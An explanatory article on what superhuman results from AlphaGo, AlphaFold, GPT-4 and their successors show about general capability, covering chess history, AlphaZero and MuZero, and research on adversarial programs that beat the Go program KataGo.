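# AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-4's exam results: what expert-level performance at one task shows about general capability

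## What does it mean to call a system superhuman at one task?

AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-4 are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that became famous for expert-level results. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The American company OpenAI built GPT-4, a language model, which is a program that learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Commentators have taken such results as signs that machines are approaching general human intelligence. How strongly each result supports that conclusion depends on what the system did, what its makers compared it with, and what else it can do.

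In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Lee held the highest professional rank, 9-dan, and had won 18 world titles. The match measured performance by games won against a single opponent, whom Google's blog post after the match called the best Go player of the past decade. The program chose its moves by combining neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions that engineers fit to examples, with a search through possible continuations of the game.

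AlphaFold was measured against laboratory results rather than a human opponent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which biologists determine through slow laboratory work. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its main test was CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. For many of the proteins, its predictions were about as good as the laboratory structures. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that DeepMind, which he co-founded, has since predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science. He and his colleague John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

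GPT-4's results came from exams written for people. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score near the top of the range for human candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The model received the questions and gave its answers as text.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

A system is superhuman in the strict sense if it is better than the best humans on a stated measure under stated conditions. Of the three results, only AlphaGo's meets this definition. AlphaFold's results came close to those of a laboratory procedure, and GPT-4's came close to those of good human candidates. People who repeat such claims tend to leave out the measure and which humans the system was compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same omission in companies' definitions of artificial general intelligence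 (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. The definitions don't specify whether the comparison is with the best human, an average one or one picked at random.

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) discusses three widely cited language benchmarks, including the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had passed the human score on all three. But the humans were typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and the tests covered only a limited version of the abilities in their names. Many of the tests also let programs find right answers through statistical quirks in the questions,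 without the skill the designers meant to test. News outlets still reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

Superhuman performance at one task is also fairly common. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade. A spreadsheet does complex financial sums in an instant. Nobody calls either of them AGI, because they are narrow systems, built or trained for one kind of task, as are AlphaGo and AlphaFold. General capability is the ability to do many different tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. GPT-4 answers exam questions, writes code and summarises documents, so it is not a narrow system, regardless of what its exam marks show.

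A single score can hide the difference between a system's average-case performance, which is how well it does on typical inputs, and its worst-case performance, which is how well it does on the inputs that are hardest for it. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is good evidence about its play against a very strong human, but poor evidence about the positions it would handle worst, because Lee had only five games in which to look for them.

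Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. Mitchell reports that it leads neural networks to make unpredictable errors. They also fail in the worst case, because an attacker can cause errors with small changes to the input that a person would not notice or would ignore.

The same worry applied to programs that did not learn from data. In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997) imagined chess on a board of 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they divide a position into regions and analyse them somewhat separately. The chess programs of the time analysed the board only as a whole, so they would have been unable to search deeply on the wider one. He does not mention anyone having tried this, but it is a good test to consider whenever a program beats a champion on the standard board.

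### Three claims that people run together

A remark such as "AlphaGo shows how far AI has come" can mean any of these:

- The trained system can do other tasks.
- Engineers can retrain the method behind it for other tasks.
- Progress at this task brings general intelligence nearer.

In its 2016 post on AlphaGo, Google made claims about both the system's learning methods and progress toward general intelligence. It wrote that the methods are general purpose and that it hoped to apply some of them to other challenges. It did not claim that AlphaGo itself could do anything except play Go. Google also called AlphaGo's win a small but significant step "along the way to making machines smart", but conceded that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

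Each claim needs its own evidence. We can test whether a trained system can do other tasks by giving it some. AlphaGo fails this test immediately because it can only output moves on a Go board. The same trained GPT-4 model was tested on many exams, so its bar exam score is a sample of the many things it can do, though people can dispute how representative that sample is. Testing whether a method is useful elsewhere takes longer, because someone has to retrain the system and then work out how much of it they rebuilt by hand. The claim about general intelligence is the hardest to check, because doing so requires some idea of what is still missing.

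Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A system that can only play Go may use a method that works for many other tasks, and even that method may fall short of general intelligence.

### Chess and the core of human intellect

People have long inferred general intelligence from skill at a single task, and for decades that task was mostly chess. Nathan Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), describes how the game came to represent the height of human intellect, so that skill at it seemed a strong sign of general intelligence. Employers acted on this belief. Early advertisements for programming jobs stressed aptitude for chess and music, and a 1965 article on choosing computer staff advised managers to "look for the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles".

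Treating chess skill as a sign of general ability has some basis in people, though Ensmenger documents the belief without giving data on whether chess players are better at other things. Strong players learned chess with the same memory, patience and capacity for planning that they use elsewhere, and had probably learned to talk and read first. But an engineer can build a machine that, unlike any person, can do nothing except play chess, so a machine's skill at the game is not a sign of those other abilities.

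The founders of AI research did not expect this. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in 1950, arguing that a machine that solved chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Scientific American later printed a blunter version of the second option, that perhaps chess does not involve thinking.

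Newell and Simon's hopes depended on the program making good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought. Ensmenger recounts that programmers soon dropped this condition because a procedure called minimax won more games. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position by how good it looks for White. Then it works backwards, assuming that White will always pick the branch with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest, until each available move has a value. Apart from the scoring formula, almost none of this requires knowledge of chess, and a faster computer plays better because it can search deeper.

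IBM's Deep Blue used this approach to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, describe it in *Deep Blue* (2001). It had 480 special-purpose chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million chess positions a second. The scoring formula built into the chips used over 8,000 features, such as king safety, trapped pieces and a rook on the seventh rank. An earlier version lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996. The rebuilt machine won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, averaging 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

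The builders put all of this effort into chess. They gave up about two plies of uniform search depth (a ply is one move by one player) so that the machine could follow forcing lines further, and they spent most of the time between the two matches designing, testing and tuning the scoring formula. It is therefore a little unfair to call the approach brute force, as people usually do.

IBM's Deep Blue was the successful chess machine of the 1958 prediction, but it did not have the core of human intellect. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, observed that the computer could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or discuss the game it had just won.

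McDermott, an AI researcher, called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent and thought its weakness was a lack of breadth. Many critics had called it unintelligent because it searched blindly through millions of positions. McDermott thought their verdict was right but their argument was bad, because any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small operations that are not intelligent individually, as the operations of single neurons presumably are not. He also argued that people cannot tell by introspection how they find a good move. His view seems right. Critics of AI still often judge how many kinds of result a program can get by looking at how it gets them, but these are separate questions.

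The method also worked poorly for Go. By McCarthy's count, a chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361, and in 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs. Researchers often called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple organism for studying large questions, but McCarthy complained that they had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He argued that to win chess tournaments, programmers had relied on computing power and given up techniques that harder problems would require, such as rejecting a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position.

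### The first-step objection and the reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI's claims from the 1960s onwards, called this style of reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has from its beginnings been "inching along a continuum" towards real AI, so that even a trivial improvement in a program brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Calling an improvement a "step" assumes that a path leads from here to the goal, which is the point in dispute.

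Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers responded by arranging a match between him and a program called MacHack, and he lost badly. Ensmenger rightly calls the defeat irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique, since Dreyfus had never claimed to be a skilled player.

Mitchell restates the fallacy as the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She finds it in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4. Dreyfus saw common sense as the obstacle on the supposed path from narrow to general intelligence, and she agrees, arguing that programs lack the basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people that lets humans cope with unfamiliar situations.

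She also argues that how hard people find a task is a bad guide to how far AI has come. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asks for whom it is challenging. Her counterexample, borrowed from the psychologist Gary Marcus, is charades. Most people find the game easy, yet it requires acting, language and an understanding of what others are thinking, and in 2021 she judged those abilities to be far beyond any AI.

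These arguments are strong against anyone who treats a narrow success as sufficient evidence of progress towards general capability, but they do not establish that narrow successes lead nowhere. The monkey example is persuasive because everyone already knows that climbing trees has little to do with rocketry, but nobody knows whether Go has as little to do with the rest of thinking. GPT-3 also fits poorly in Mitchell's list. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one trained GPT-3 model handled many kinds of text task, so calling GPT-3 a step towards something more general was at least not the same mistake as saying so of Deep Blue.

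The usual reply to Dreyfus, which Hassabis also gives, concedes that the trained system is narrow but argues that the method is general. After AlphaGo, DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone and beat the best specialised chess programs of its day. AlphaProof later applied the same kind of learning and search to formal mathematical proofs. Writing about AlphaZero two decades after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov held that chess was still "a laboratory of cognition" despite the dominance of machines. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, whereas the minimax search used in Deep Blue never produced a strong Go program.

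Hassabis's account of his own company's work shows some of the reply's limits. He names no algorithm that AlphaFold took from AlphaGo. He says the Go result showed that AI could cope with an enormous number of possibilities, which encouraged DeepMind to try proteins. He grants that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", but thinks they have a place as tools on the way to AGI. A general model that needed a protein's structure could call on AlphaFold for it. AlphaFold would stay as narrow as it is now, and the generality would have to come from the model that calls it.

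## How did AlphaGo win, and what carried over to other tasks?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess using minimax search, which does not work well for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, reports that Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess and longer games, about 150 moves compared with 80. No computer can search every possible sequence of moves. Stopping the search early, as Deep Blue did, was not much help either, because programmers had no good formula for judging an unfinished Go position.

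AlphaGo used neural networks to get round both problems. Its policy network suggested moves worth considering, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position.

### Training on human games and on self-play

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move, and training raises the probability of the move the human chose. On positions held back for testing, the most accurate version ranked the human's move first 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

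That version did not play in the matches. It took 55 milliseconds per position, while a network slightly less accurate at predicting human moves (55.4%) took 5. When AlphaGo used the slower network in its search, it won only 5% of timed games against the version that used the faster one.

A network that imitates people also learns their mistakes. DeepMind therefore trained a copy of the policy network by self-play, in about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. When the network won, the training procedure made the moves it had played more probable, and when it lost, less probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

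The value network had to predict the result of a game from a single position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but its predictions were much less accurate on new games. The mean squared error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the result, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on whole games can memorise who won each one without learning what a winning position looks like.

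DeepMind replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. In each game, the imitation network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random move, and the stronger self-play network finished the game. Only the position just after the random move and the game's final result went into the training data. Since each game now supplied one position, memorising games would have helped the network little. Its error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap between the two had almost closed. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 may overstate the improvement, because the two figures come from different kinds of game.

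### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo combined the networks in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Minimax works through every branch that it cannot rule out, whereas this method simulates many lines of play from the current position and spends most of them on promising moves. For each move in the tree, the program keeps three numbers:

- Q is the average evaluation of the lines that have gone through the move.
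- P is the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- N is the number of lines that have gone through the move so far.

At each step of a line, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the move's average evaluation in the search so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The program can therefore choose a move because it has done well so far, or because it has a high P and few visits.

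Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. Move A has a Q of 0.52, a P of 0.40 and 9 visits, so its score is 0.52 + 0.40/10 = 0.56. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.16 and 1 visit, so its score is 0.50 + 0.16/2 = 0.58. The search tries B next, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. If the Q values stay the same, the search continues like this:

| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next to explore |
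|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.580 | B |
| 9 | 2 | 0.560 | 0.553 | A |
| 10 | 2 | 0.556 | 0.553 | A |
| 11 | 2 | 0.553 | 0.553 | tie |
| 11 | 3 | 0.553 | 0.540 | A |

A third visit to B lowers its score to 0.54, which sends the search back to A until A has had 19 visits. In a real search, Q changes with every visit, so B would stay in contention if the extra lines went well. The full formula also multiplies the bonus by a constant of 5 and by the square root of the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, so a move's bonus grows when the search visits other moves.

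When the search adds a new position to the tree, the policy network supplies P for each move available there. AlphaGo evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a cruder policy plays the game out to the end. The cruder policy matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo then uses the average to update Q for every move that led to the position. The version that used both kinds of evaluation won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

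When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Playing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, because Q is an average and can be high by luck when it covers only a few lines.

The program took P from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that this worked better, presumably because people consider a range of good moves, whereas the self-play network had learned to concentrate on one.

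### The matches

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0. They also played five faster, informal games, and Fan Hui won two. They had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, and Google DeepMind's summary, *AlphaGo*, gives only the 5–0 score. Winning eight of ten games is still a strong result, but it suggests a smaller lead over Fan Hui than the official score does.

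Five months later an improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to professional commentators. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis said that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

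The selection rule helps explain how a program that started by imitating people could find such a move. A move with a tiny P gets a small bonus, but if the few lines the search tries through it go well, its high Q leads the search back to it. Q depends partly on the value network, which learned from self-play.

AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Lee's move 78 in that game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to DeepMind. AlphaGo's search concentrates on likely moves, so it may well have neglected this one. That would explain the loss, although DeepMind says only that the move helped Lee to win. Researchers have since beaten much stronger Go programs by looking for positions that the programs misjudge.

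### What the later programs did without

People gave AlphaGo more than the 30 million positions. Its networks also received features computed specifically for Go, such as whether a move would capture stones in a ladder (a chase that can run across the board). The crude policy used for rollouts included handwritten rules.

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, had none of this. It was given the rules, took only the stones on the board as input, and began by playing at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one network supplies both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. In each position of a self-play game, the search looks ahead and usually produces better move probabilities than the network alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the winner. The improved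 network then makes the next round of searching stronger.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and its opponent ran on 48.

AlphaGo Zero had a better network design as well as no human examples to learn from, so the lack of human examples does not account for its whole 100–0 win. DeepMind tested the design changes separately on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same general design but used human games and features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.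 This shows that human examples were unnecessary, and they may have done some harm.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations they had not known. Yet it learned ladders, one of the first things a human beginner learns, only late in training. Its strength depended heavily on search. The final network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it could search.

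AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The earlier programs had made use of Go's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero did not use it. It used almost the same settings for all three games. In 100-game matches at a minute a move, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

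DeepMind used the same method to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Nothing learned in one game carried over to another. The chess network chooses among 4,672 possible moves and the Go network among 362, so neither could produce a legal move in the other's game.

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is fair if "general" describes the method. Hassabis goes further and writes that AlphaZero mastered "any 2-player perfect information game", meaning any game in which both players can see the full state of play, but the 2017 paper reports tests on only three games.

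AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to determine what position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose search doesn't need them. MuZero converts what it observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a set of numbers. It also learns a function that takes those numbers and a possible action and returns a new set, along with a predicted reward. The search runs on these numbers instead of on real positions. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as MuZero can use them to predict the reward, the best move and the eventual result.

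MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. Looking ahead mattered much less in the Atari games than in Go. MuZero's Atari performance levelled off at about 100 simulated lines per move, and it played well even with one.

| Program | Learned from human games | Search used the actual rules | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
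| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

Like AlphaZero, MuZero had to learn each game separately, but DeepMind's engineers had less to build by hand for each new one.

### What the method needs

The method needs a way to look ahead, and in a board game the rules provide a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the lack of such a simulator had kept this kind of planning out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. MuZero can learn its own model, but only by acting in its environment and seeing what happens. The 2019 version was also designed for environments where an action in a given situation always has the same effect, and according to the paper, it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

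This kind of training also needs a clear reward. Go has an undisputed winner, and an Atari game keeps score. Teaching a class or drafting a contract has no comparable measure of success. Someone could invent a score for such work, but the program would learn to raise that score, which might not mean doing the work well.

The largest practical obstacle is often the number of trials needed. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, scored well below the full version. A computer can restart a lost video game immediately and run thousands of copies at once, which a doctor trying out treatments cannot do.

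Some valuable tasks outside games meet these conditions. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, which is why AlphaProof could use AlphaZero's kind of learning. Hassabis also counts AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for more efficient code and found a new way to multiply matrices. A computer can run the code and time it, so this task also has a clear score. His claim fits DeepMind's "AI co-scientist" less well. In that system, several AI agents debate hypotheses, and it reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. That is impressive, but it took the researchers' experiments to show whether the hypothesis was right, and a program cannot run millions of such experiments overnight.

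Other programs have also adopted only parts of the method. Stockfish, the chess program that lost to AlphaZero, still uses minimax to search millions of positions a second, but now scores them with a neural network. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes its current version as the strongest chess program in the world.

### What people learned from the programs

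Professional Go players now train with programs descended from AlphaGo, and their play has changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured one such change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to estimate how much the fate of each group of stones and each contested area depends on the others. They combined these estimates into a single number called strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

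Tension was fairly flat until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals after 2016 come close to the level of Leela Zero, another strong Go program. The paper attributes the rise to learning from AI. The best evidence it gives is that tension is lower among higher-ranked players, so an ordinary improvement in play should not have raised it.

The early part of the rise is harder to explain this way. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first tree-search programs, such as Crazy Stone, appeared around 2008. But the best programs were still no stronger than advanced amateurs in 2011, so it is not obvious why professionals would have copied them. The surge after 2016 fits the explanation much better. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier studies that link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns.

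In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn particular ideas from AlphaZero. Changes in style do not show whether people can do this. The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something absent from human games, and turned them into puzzles. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

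All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Three of them attempted only 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth attempted 16, so the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice. It therefore gives modest evidence that the grandmasters learned something new.

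One of AlphaZero's ideas combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and in one line this meant giving up the queen for a lasting positional advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Another idea involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster who studied that one found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They suspect that players found it hard to set aside familiar principles, such as getting the king to safety early.

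Grandmasters had to work these ideas out from AlphaZero's moves, because it cannot explain them in words. General language models can write explanations, but so far these have not been very good. Press and Golubev asked eight models how the positions after a chess program's preferred move differ from those after a weaker move, then checked whether each answer held in new positions. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the best model scored 17.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Many answers described a detail that happened to fit the examples, such as which square a queen stood on.

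The researchers then had each model collect general ideas that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and used those ideas for the explanations. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of any model. Fifteen titled chess players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which, and chose the new kind 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference.

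## How can a weak program beat a superhuman Go program?

Lee Sedol had five games to find positions that AlphaGo misjudged. A computer can play a million games to look for such positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this approach against KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program.

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and chooses its moves by tree search. Its strength depends on how many visits, or lines of play, the search makes before each move. The researchers estimated that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits a move. At 512 visits, they estimated its Elo rating at 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player.

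### Training against a frozen copy

In self-play, a program's opponent improves along with it. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small new network to beat one fixed version of KataGo that did not learn from the games. A strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly is called an adversarial policy. The attacking program learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The attacker therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but it did not need access to the numbers inside the network.

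The attacker started out playing at random and would have learned little from losing every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gave that version more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

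Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but by something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when it appeared to be far ahead, but under the computer rules it was using, a few uncaptured enemy stones were enough to stop its territory from counting. The researchers patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was harmless, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched version, and it used a very different strategy.

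### The ring

The second attack involves Go's rule for capturing stones. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker played badly from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group that, by any normal judgement, was already lost. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of connected stones. From move 74, over more than a hundred moves, the attacker built a wall around the outside of the ring, which now lay between two sets of enemy stones and was running out of liberties. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost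 the ring, which lost it the game.

KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wu has a plausible explanation, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from nearby points on the board. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. If it counts liberties this way, the total will be right for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, however, the count can go all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is. Large rings are rare in normal games, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method.

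One test by Wang and colleagues supports the part of this explanation about rings. They changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This shows that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't prove that the network double-counts liberties.

### A winner that loses to beginners

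The second attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. When KataGo used 10 million visits a move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, the attacker still won 72% of the time. With only 50 games, the true rate could be anywhere from under 60% to over 80%.

More search helps KataGo. For each of ten games KataGo lost, the team's Go expert identified the last position from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found a good move in eight of those positions. But the attacker had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

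Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with about half as much computing power as the final one, won 94% of its games.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These tests were slightly unfair to the attacker, which used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because its strategy often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

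This makes the results non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. A single rating cannot represent such results. On the Elo scale, winning 95.7% of games against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 points, which would put the attacker above 5,000 and more than 1,000 points ahead of the best human. Earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. The attacker's losses to amateurs also show that it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo and is not simply a better Go program.

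People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program on the same server. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He later beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each running at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs, including the Chinese program FineArt.

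The attacking program did much worse against opponents it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are still remarkable for a program that plays at a beginner's level, since the best humans almost never beat either opponent.

### Three attempts at a defence

An amateur can learn to avoid the trap from one sentence of advice. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, tested three ways of teaching KataGo to avoid it too. They then trained new attackers against each defence, usually starting from an old attacker, and every defence failed against at least one of them.

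| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
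| Transformer network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu had begun the simplest defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Within months the original attacker was losing nearly every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

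Tseng and colleagues then found an attack on the December 2023 version that did not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Normally it could capture one stone back, but the attacker arranges the board so that this would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The exchange revives one of the attacker's lost groups. The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

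Wu added positions from this "gift" attack to the training, and by May 2024 the attack won none of 200 games, down from a 91% win rate. In response, the researchers retrained an older ring attacker, which found a bigger, oblong ring that worked.

For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but still often lost to the last round's attacker and to a fresh attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions. The defence did help, since the fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. It also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the original, undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

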